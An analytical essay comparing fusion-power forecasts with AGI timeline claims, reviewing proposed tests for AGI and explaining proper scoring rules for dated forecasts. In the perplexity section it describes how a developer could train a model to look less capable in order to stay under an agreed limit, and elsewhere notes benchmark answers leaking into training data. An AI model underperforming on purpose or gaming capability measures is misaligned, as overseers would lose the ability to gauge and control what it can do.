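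The length of each step affects how much delay an unexpected problem causes. In the earlier model of hidden steps, a 50% chance of each step revealing another doubled the expected wait from 30 years to 60. If AGI also had five known steps and the same chance of new ones, but each step took six months instead of six years, the expected wait would rise from two and a half years to five. A forecaster who counted only the known steps would underestimate the expected wait by half in both cases, but the error would be 30 years for fusion and two and a half years for AGI.

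### Money, products and the finish line

Worldwide spending on fusion reached nearly $1.3 billion a year in the early 1980s, about $4 billion in today's money, before the long decline in the American budget. In 2025 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, over 70 times as much, and have increased their spending since. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may be spending because they fear falling behind, so the sums are weak evidence that AGI is near.

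World of Weird Things blames fusion's slow progress partly on its "shoestring budget". If that is right, the comparison with AI is weaker, because AI is not short of money. But NIF's missed deadline suggests that fusion's main problem was physics, in which case AI's funding gives us less reason to expect AI to avoid similar delays.

AI companies also have products to sell, while no fusion company has sold electricity from fusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. AI companies therefore depend less on promises about the distant future, although good sales of today's systems don't show that AGI is close.

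AI may also speed up its own development, which fusion machines can't do. Suppose the remaining research on AGI would take ten years at today's pace. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, that part would take 0.9 years and the rest would take one, for a total of 1.9 years. If AI made only half of the work ten times faster, the total would be 5.5 years, because the other half would still take five. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Sarma and colleagues note that shortages of hardware, data or new ideas could hold research back, and that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace.

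Fusion forecasters have a clearer target than AGI forecasters. A deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product of roughly 6 × 10²¹ to ignite, so researchers in 1995 could calculate that TFTR was short by a factor of about eight. No one can calculate how far today's AI is from AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the meaning of the term has shifted since it was confined to technical papers. A company could meet its AGI date by adopting an easier definition, which isn't possible for a fusion company that has promised to put electricity on the grid.

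### From demonstration to economic use

Success in both fields tends to reveal more work. John Holdren, a plasma physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, judges that the problems after energy breakeven are "not much easier than the breakeven problem itself". In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), he cites NIF's fuel pellets, which cost around $10,000 each when he last checked and would have to cost a few cents in a power plant. In AI, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. Researchers then wrote a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o1 scored about 8% on it, and the best models had reached 37% by early 2026. AI researchers keep finding that the tests their models do well on left something out, but models improve on the next test much faster than fusion researchers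 can build a machine.

A working fusion plant might still be too expensive to use. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, combined cost estimates from 56 publications. In 2018 dollars, electricity from the first magnetic plant would cost about $207 per megawatt-hour, falling to about $115 by the tenth. The fall depends on how quickly builders learn. If costs drop by a fraction *x* each time the number of plants doubles, then

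cost of the nth plant = cost of the first × (1 − x)^d,

where *d* is the number of doublings, about 3.3 for ten plants. The average estimates for construction are $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,086 for the tenth, which implies that *x* is about 20%.

That is roughly the rate for solar panels, and it is probably too optimistic for fusion. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a "large discrepancy" between the rates people had assumed and a sensible range, according to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*. The blog Live in the Future gives their range as 2 to 8%. At 8%, the tenth plant would cost about $9,500 per kilowatt, and at 2% about $11,800. (Böhnlein and colleagues give the Zurich range as 8 to 20%, apparently confusing it with the rates the Zurich group was criticising.)

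Böhnlein's group favours renewables, and most of its sources date from 1985 to 2015, before companies had the new superconducting magnets. Even so, a first plant in the 2030s would be little evidence of when fusion will become a major source of power.

AI, like fusion, has a gap between technical results and economic benefit. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the trial shows why good test scores, or even satisfied users, don't establish an economic benefit. But businesses can already measure what AI does for them, whereas fusion's costs are still hypothetical.

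### Which reference class?

Fusion's first forecasters had a reference class too. Scientists had built a working reactor only four years after discovering fission, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three. These successes made fusion power look manageable, and Bhabha reasoned from the fission reactor in the same way in 1955. Spitzer planned to learn within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have a prototype running within ten. But fission was fairly easy to control, and fusion researchers barely understood plasma, which escaped from their machines much faster than theory predicted.

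People who think AGI is near sometimes compare it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The comparison requires that the main theoretical breakthroughs have already happened and that a huge engineering effort can do the rest, a condition described in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020). The paper judged AGI research at the time much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the project. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but researchers still disagree about whether existing methods will be enough. If they are, AGI has more in common with the bomb in 1942; otherwise, it may have more in common with fusion in 1952, when researchers didn't yet know what they were missing.

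The choice of class greatly affects any discount. In October 2026, Hassabis gave a range with a midpoint of April 2029, two and a half years later. The table shows that wait multiplied by the ratio of actual to predicted waits in other cases.

| Reference class | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity, IEA projection of 2009 | 0.33 | August 2027 |
| Driverless cars, Brin's claim of 2012 | 1.6 | October 2030 |
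| Four fusion machines, median | 2 | October 2031 |
| AI company leaders' six-month claims | 1 to 3 | April 2029 to April 2034 |
| Computer chess champion, Simon's claim of 1957 | 4 | October 2036 |
| Fusion power, Cockcroft's estimate of 1958 | At least 3.4 | Mid-2035 or later |

These dates are not forecasts of AGI. Most of the ratios come from a single case, and applying any of them assumes that a delay grows in proportion to the predicted wait. Someone who chooses the reference class after seeing the table can also get almost any date. The AI leaders' claims, for which Todd suggested the range, are the closest match because they involve the same speakers and the same technology. But those claims concerned near milestones, and the error in a six-month prediction may not scale up to a prediction spanning several years.

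Fusion's record therefore can't show how many years to add to an AGI date, and people who reject the comparison are right about that. The number depends on how long each remaining step takes and how many steps are missing from the list, and evidence about both has to come from AI. Fusion's lessons about claims carry over much better, because they depend on how people word and revise promises. Cockcroft's "twenty plus" years came to refer to an easier goal within months, and Helion dropped the word "net" from its aim for Polaris. Someone checking an AGI date should look for the same changes and give the date less weight if the speaker gains from being believed.

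## What could settle whether AGI has arrived?

When Hassabis's range ends in October 2029, somebody will have to decide whether a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities exists. People have already written tests for AGI or something close to it. Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a percentage score. Two public bets and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft left the decision to human judges. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) takes an economic approach and measures paid work. The AI Futures Project bases its "Automated Coder" milestone on how a company would behave.

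| Test | What it requires | Judge | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an Atari game | Metaculus | Open, median forecast September 2027 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and scores highly on knowledge and programming | Any of three routes, described below | Open, median forecast November 2030 |
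| AGI score | Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability | Whoever runs the tests | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Kapor and Kurzweil's bet | A computer passes a long Turing test by the end of 2029 | Three interviewers | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | A panel | Open |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement | OpenAI declares AGI and experts verify it | An independent panel | Apparently dropped in April 2026 |
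| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a professional's on freelance projects | Human graders | Best score 41.3% |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program | Nobody named | Median forecasts of mid-2028 and mid-2030 in April |

### Benchmark tests

In a Turing test, a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Metaculus's weaker AGI question requires an AI to pass the kind of Turing test that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), drew five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and was resolved as "Ambiguous". The weaker AGI question can still be resolved because it accepts a test of the same type, but someone now has to decide which tests are similar enough.

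In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported his count under a headline about GPT-4.5 nearing the milestone. But the question requires one system to meet all four conditions, and Mollick credited three different models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the language test and GPT-4 for the exam. GPT-3 may not have passed the language test, either. On the original version, which asks what a pronoun refers to, OpenAI's highest published score for GPT-3 was 89.7%, below the required 90%.

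Newer models might well meet all four conditions, but somebody has to run the tests on one of them. Few companies have a reason to spend money testing a model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from 1984, so the question could stay open long after AI can meet the conditions.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the stronger question's more demanding terms. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. Given suitable robotic hands and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt and average 90% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with at least 75% in every subject.

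A system could fail that last requirement by answering correctly. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, including wrong answers in the official key. A system that knows virology very well might therefore score below 75%, and one that had memorised the key would pass. Sarma and colleagues report evidence that questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data, so memorising is a real possibility. They also note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because the best models score close to the maximum.

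The stronger question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Developers could game the second route, since they benefit from making the statement and can do so without demonstrating the model car task.

Someone on Manifold also asked whether the question is too easy, because a rigid system that can't acquire new abilities might meet every condition. Traders in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76%. That figure is weak evidence, because few people had bet and they used play money. The market will also resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the conditions AGI, the kind of judgement Metaculus wrote its criteria to avoid.

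Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten areas of ability taken from a theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each area counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a later model could score 90% and still be unable to form such memories. Requiring a minimum score in every area would solve this problem, though the 75% rule for MMLU shows that a minimum works only if the test questions are sound.

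### Expert judgement

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat those of at least two of the three people.

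Shorter tests have already proved too easy. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then picked which one was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. With the persona, judges chose the machine more often than the real person, so the result depended heavily on how the model was told to act. Later that year, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

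Kapor and Kurzweil's two-hour interviews should be much harder to pass by bluffing. But a very capable system could fail them, because companies train their assistants to admit to being AI and to refuse some requests that a person would laugh at. Someone would have to build a version that lies about being AI, then arrange 24 hours of interviews. If nobody does, Kapor could win the bet regardless of what AI can do by 2029.

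The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, covers more kinds of work. Its ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Two come from a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022, described in Marcus and Wadhwa's *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*. One is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The other is to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

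AI has made great progress on the proofs. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had converted a proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer can check, in 24 days. Staff directed the agents, and the judges would have to decide whether that matters. The code task is harder to settle, since judges can find bugs but can't easily show that none remain. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, security software that much of the internet relied on.

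Three other tasks require "Pulitzer-caliber" books, "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and "Nobel-caliber" discoveries. Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win, including at least one of these three, so his bet with Marcus may depend on the judges' taste. The judges may also have to rule too early, because the discoveries will be at most three years old. Peter Higgs published his prediction of a new particle in 1964 and received the Nobel Prize for it in 2013.

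OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake. From 2019, their partnership excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could sell. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not identify the panel's members or the definition they would apply.

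The arrangement lasted six months, until Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026 that the revenue payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and The Verge both concluded that this ended the AGI clause. When Greg Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right. An outside panel was a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from disputing it, but the companies evidently preferred fixed dates to a payment that depended on the panel's verdict.

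### Economic measures

An earlier version of the same contract used a financial test instead of expert opinion. According to documents described in press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can measure profit, but it is poor evidence of general intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. Yet an AI that could do every job would fail the test if competition drove its price down to cost.

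Measures of the whole economy have a different weakness, since they may change too late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. If AGI took as long to show up in the figures, a government relying on them would find out years after it needed to act.

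The Remote Labor Index measures work more directly. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files the freelancer got, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers keep most of the projects private so that developers can't easily train their models on them.

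The best score on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, when Anthropic published results for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This is strong evidence of rapid progress on real work, but the index has no pass mark for AGI. It also leaves out jobs that involve working in a team or talking with the client, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that AI could do a manager's job.

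### The behaviour of companies

Companies' actions can be more informative than their announcements, because replacing staff with software that doesn't work is expensive. The Automated Coder milestone relies on this. Programmers at AI companies use AI constantly, so it is hard to measure how much of the work each does. The milestone is instead defined by whether losing its programmers or losing its AI would hurt the company more. A company would rather lose the programmers only if it thought AI was worth more on its own than they were.

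No company has to make this choice, so outsiders can't observe what one would choose. An executive could answer in an interview, but the answer would be hypothetical and would also serve as advertising. AI could also pass without matching people at every part of the job, if its speed made up for what it did badly. The AI Futures Project has a separate, much higher standard for AGI, which requires an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

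Companies can also be wrong about what AI can do. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again. Anyone who had treated its staffing as proof that AGI had arrived would have had to retract that conclusion 15 months later. A test based on companies' behaviour should therefore require the change to last, perhaps for two years, though that would delay the answer.

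Questions about announcements are the easiest to settle. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. Even this wording would have been hard to apply a year later, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally believed AGI had arrived and headlines attributed the claim to OpenAI.

### Perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring AI capability by perplexity, a much simpler yardstick. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They wanted AI companies to use it in agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit.

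Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

Suppose the model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of ln *p* is about −1.39, so the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had four equally likely words to choose from.

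The measure is precise and easy to compute, and it can keep tracking improvement for longer than an exam can. But it has no natural threshold for when a model becomes as capable as a person. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it could do very little of their work. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they didn't say where to set it or who would check compliance.

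Four days after their post, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, which can make it much better at those tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep adding abilities through reinforcement learning.

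Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but under a limit they would also benefit from looking less capable. A developer could game the measure by training a model to predict the measured kind of text slightly worse. Kaplan's objections seem right if perplexity is the only measure, but they are less damaging if it is one of several, because it would be easy to spot a model whose perplexity barely changed while its score on real work doubled.

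### Several thresholds instead of one word

Fusion researchers can avoid many of these arguments because they have separate names for separate achievements, such as scientific breakeven and net electricity. AI researchers could name separate achievements in a similar way.

| Fusion | Comparable step for AI | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Q above 1 | One system outperforms professionals on a sample of tasks | Blind grading |
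| Net electricity | Using the system saves more working time than people spend instructing, checking and correcting it | Time records from users |
| Demonstration plant | The system does an employee's whole job for six months | Trials at several employers |
| Commercial plant | Employers choose it over people for most digital work, at a price that covers its costs | Employment and sales figures |

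The difference between the first two steps can be large. Suppose a job takes a professional 10 hours. With AI, someone spends *c* hours on instructions and checking, and does the whole job again if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds a fraction *s* of the time, the average human time per job is

c + 10 × (1 − s),

which is less than 10 only when *s* is greater than *c* ÷ 10. At a success rate of 41%, the AI saves about an hour per job if checking takes three hours and wastes almost two if checking takes six. Companies would need to state what they counted, as Helion's dispute over "net electricity" shows.

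Separate thresholds would also narrow disagreements. Brockman could be right that the first had been reached even if a critic was right that the fourth had not. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that, in monitoring AI, combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure.

The main objection is that a list can miss the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Developers can train a system for every item on a known list, and the system may then fail at the first task the list omits. This has happened with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5%. The following March, the puzzles' creators released a harder set that people could still solve, and the version of o3 that OpenAI later sold scored about 3% on it. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters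 expected the best score on the harder set to reach about 96% before 2027. Developers closed the gap in under two years, but results on the first set could not have revealed it.

Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" meant to measure generality directly. A judge designs several days of computer work for either an AI or a skilled person, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The developers don't know the work in advance, so they can't prepare for it specifically. However, the result depends on which tasks one judge chooses. Drawing many tasks at random from a very large list keeps the work unpredictable and removes most of the judge's influence, though it still can't include kinds of work that don't exist yet.

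### Rewriting Musk's claim

Musk's August claim that AI will be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027 is a good one to practise on because it has a deadline and a defined scope. He made it in a reply to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, and excluded work that involves "shaping atoms". The Free Press Journal weakened the claim slightly by reporting that AI would "match or exceed" human ability. It also listed fields such as law, accounting and customer support, but took them from a summary circulating online, so an auditor shouldn't attribute the list to Musk.

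Questions are often unclear even when they are written to be clear. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write roughly 745,000 forecasting questions from news articles, each with a source, a date and a required form of answer. A second model rejected 60% of the question-and-answer pairs, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. Musk's question needs more detail than these, which concerned events that had already been reported.

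| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system outperforms professionals on a random sample of digital work |
| Tasks | 200 tasks drawn from O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, leaving out any that need physical work. The draw takes place after the developers have stopped changing the system |
| Comparison group | For each task, three people with at least five years in the occupation, on normal pay, with their usual software but no generative AI |
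| Judge | Three graders from the same occupation, who don't know which work is the AI's. The majority decides |
| Source | A public report from an independent testing organisation, including all the work and grades |
| Deadline | The developers give testers the system by 31 December 2027, and the report appears by 30 June 2028 |
| Disputes | A panel with one member chosen by Musk, one by a critic and three by the testing organisation can replace a faulty task with the next one drawn. It can't change the pass mark |

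Some of these choices affect the result. O*NET's descriptions are short, so somebody has to turn "prepare tax returns" into a particular client's return, and a strange client would help the accountant more than an easy one would help the AI. Banning generative AI for the professionals makes the test easier for the AI to pass, because by 2027 many of them will use it every day. The ban is still reasonable, since "superhuman" normally means better than unaided people.

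Setting the pass mark is the hardest part. On a strict reading, "anything" means every task and "superhuman" means better than the best people. The AI would have to beat all three professionals on nearly every task, say 195 out of 200 to allow for a few grading mistakes. On a looser reading, Musk was describing digital work in general, and beating the middle-ranked professional on 160 tasks would be enough. Both are fair readings of a short post. If a system beat the middle-ranked professional on 176 tasks and all three on 120, Musk would be right only on the looser reading.

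No sample can fully confirm the strict reading. A system that fails at 1.5% of all digital tasks would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 200, because 0.985^200 is roughly 0.05. On the looser reading, a system able to beat the middle professional on only 78% of all digital tasks would still have more than one chance in four of reaching 160 in the sample. The terms should therefore state beforehand that the count in the sample decides the question, however close the result.

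Musk should choose between the readings before the test, and if he won't, an auditor can publish both results. The September version that Mehta reported would need a separate question because it is no longer limited to digital work. If the average task took 10 hours and the professionals earned $60 an hour, their work would cost $360,000 (200 × 3 × 10 × $60) before grading. By the time Marcus and Wadhwa wrote about Marcus's 2022 bet, its supporters had offered $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

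## How should a dated claim be scored?

If an independent panel ran the test of Musk's claim, it would answer yes or no. That would be enough to grade Musk, who gave no probability. To compare someone who put the chance at 55% with someone who put it at 95%, an auditor also needs a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

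Brier score = (p − y)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, one who was certain and wrong gets 1, and one who said 50% gets 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome).

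It is also 0 for someone who was certain and right, but it has no upper limit.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to find a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. They trace the log score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, the mathematician who later forecast ultraintelligent machines.

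Simpler scores are easy to game. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works this out for whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who exaggerates and says 5% scores 0.80.

A score is proper if forecasters expect their best result from stating what they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but says *p*. The score they should expect is

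q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. The same is true of the log score.

Marking forecasts as hits or misses is a weaker method. It gives forecasters no reason to lie, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that it can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of 50%, such as 51% and 99%. The Brier score, where lower is better, can distinguish between them. In the bet behind the AI Forecast Ledger's only hit, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71 and Christiano's 8% scores 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

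The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain. By Metaculus's figures, someone who raises a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves their log score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. Their Brier score if wrong barely worsens, from 0.980 to 0.998. In late 2024 Musk was "100%" sure that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. If it doesn't, his Brier score will be 1 and his log score infinite. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

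Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. An auditor should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

### What calibration adds

Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this shows the direction of an error, which an average score doesn't. The students Buehler studied, for example, were overconfident even about the deadlines they felt surest of meeting. When a forecaster gives dates by which events have even odds of happening, an auditor can check whether about half of them happen by then. If only a tenth do, the forecaster's dates are too early.

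A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose researchers reach five out of ten milestones. Someone who gave each milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gave 90% to the five that happened and 10% to the others was slightly underconfident, but has a better score of 0.01. Statisticians call forecasts sharp when their probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. The statistician Gneiting notes in lecture slides that scoring rules address calibration and sharpness together, so a proper score is the better headline number, with calibration as a useful check.

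### From one deadline to a range of dates

An auditor can score "a 50% chance of AGI by 2030" as a single yes-or-no question. A more informative forecast gives a probability for every year, and the auditor can check for each year whether the event had happened by then. In the invented example below, it happens in 2027.

| Arrival by the end of | A's forecast | B's forecast | Happened by then? | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
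|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | No | 0.2500 | 0.0100 |
| 2026 | 80% | 20% | No | 0.6400 | 0.0400 |
| 2027 | 95% | 30% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.4900 |
| 2028 | 99% | 40% | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.3600 |
| Total through 2027 | | | | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Total through 2028 | | | | 0.89 | 0.90 |

B wins comfortably if the auditor stops scoring at the end of 2027, but loses that lead if the auditor includes one more year, because B thought the event probably wouldn't have happened even by the end of 2028. Since the choice of final year can decide the winner, the auditor has to set the scoring window before anyone knows the outcome.

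A scoring rule that stops when the event happens isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already. The honest probabilities of arrival by the end of each of the four years are then 30%, 51%, 66% and 76%. But if scoring stops with the event, the forecast for 2028 counts only if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027. In that case the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 30%, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 30% instead of the honest 76%.

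The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same calculation for every moment instead of once a year:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − outcome at t)² dt.

Here F(t) is the stated probability of arrival by time *t*, and the outcome is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The score is in years, and for a forecaster who is certain of one date, it equals the gap between that date and the event. If the event comes in 2031, a forecaster who was certain of 2036 scores 5 years. One who gave even odds to 2026 and 2036 scores 2.5 years, half the penalty, because they admitted uncertainty.

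The full CRPS covers all future time, which doesn't work for AGI. If AGI arrived, someone who had given a 10% chance that it never would be penalised 0.01 for every year afterwards, forever. A fixed window removes this problem too.

Applying the log score to the year of arrival gives a different winner at the end of 2027. A had put 15% on arrival during that year (95% minus 80%) and B only 10%, so A wins with a score of 1.90 to B's 2.30. The log score ignores the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen, as *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) explains, so the 80% that A had put on earlier years has no effect. The CRPS is the better main score for dates, since a forecaster who is off by one year deserves more credit than one who is off by 20.

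### Scoring before the event happens

Medical statisticians often have to score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, because trials usually end while some patients are still alive. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, describe a general solution, which is to cut off the forecast and the outcome at the same date, *c*. If the event hasn't happened by then, the CRPS becomes

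∫ F(t)² dt, from the start to c.

If the event has happened by *c*, the forecaster's penalty also includes (1 − F(t))², added up from the event until *c*. The example's totals through 2028 follow this rule in yearly steps.

The auditor stops the penalty at the closing date whether or not the event has happened, because stopping it in only one case can reward false forecasts. An earlier version of the CRPS for unfinished trials kept penalising doubt indefinitely if the event had happened, but stopped at the closing date if it hadn't. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that forecasters could then do best by claiming that the event was certain to have happened by the closing date. In their constructed example, where lower scores are better, the true probabilities scored 3.88 and a set of false ones scored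 1.65. They also proved that the log score stays proper if an unfinished claim scores −ln(1 − F(c)). If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, someone who gave it a 40% chance by then scores 0.51, and someone who gave it 5% scores 0.05.

Jonkers and colleagues also allow closing dates to vary at random, as long as the closing date is independent of when the event happens, given other known facts. An auditor who publishes a scorecard whenever an AI company makes a big announcement would break that condition.

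Even a proper score can mislead people before the window closes. At the end of 2026, A's score is 0.89 and B's is 0.05, and someone who had said 0% every year would have a perfect score of 0. Until the event happens, the forecaster with the latest dates always looks best. An auditor can address this by publishing every possible final score along with the current one.

| When the event happens | A's final score | B's final score |
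|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2028 | 1.79 | 0.50 |
| Later or never | 2.77 | 0.30 |

The table shows that A can still win, though only if the event comes in 2027 and only by a hair.

Milestone forecasts have the opposite bias. If someone predicts a benchmark score for the end of the year, AI can beat it in July, which shows the forecast was too low, but nobody can show it was too high until December. In October 2026 Todd reported that three of his forecasts were inside his ranges and the other two were much too slow. At least two of the three were for the end of 2026, so they could still turn out wrong. His finding that most people underestimated AI is probably right, but an auditor should grade a batch of forecasts only after all of their deadlines have passed.

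### Claims made in words

Most public claims don't include a probability. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a quiz that asked people to put numbers on common phrases. The figures below come from Thimons (2026), who tabulated the answers of 5,174 people in *Tidy Tuesday*. The range leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

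| Phrase | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
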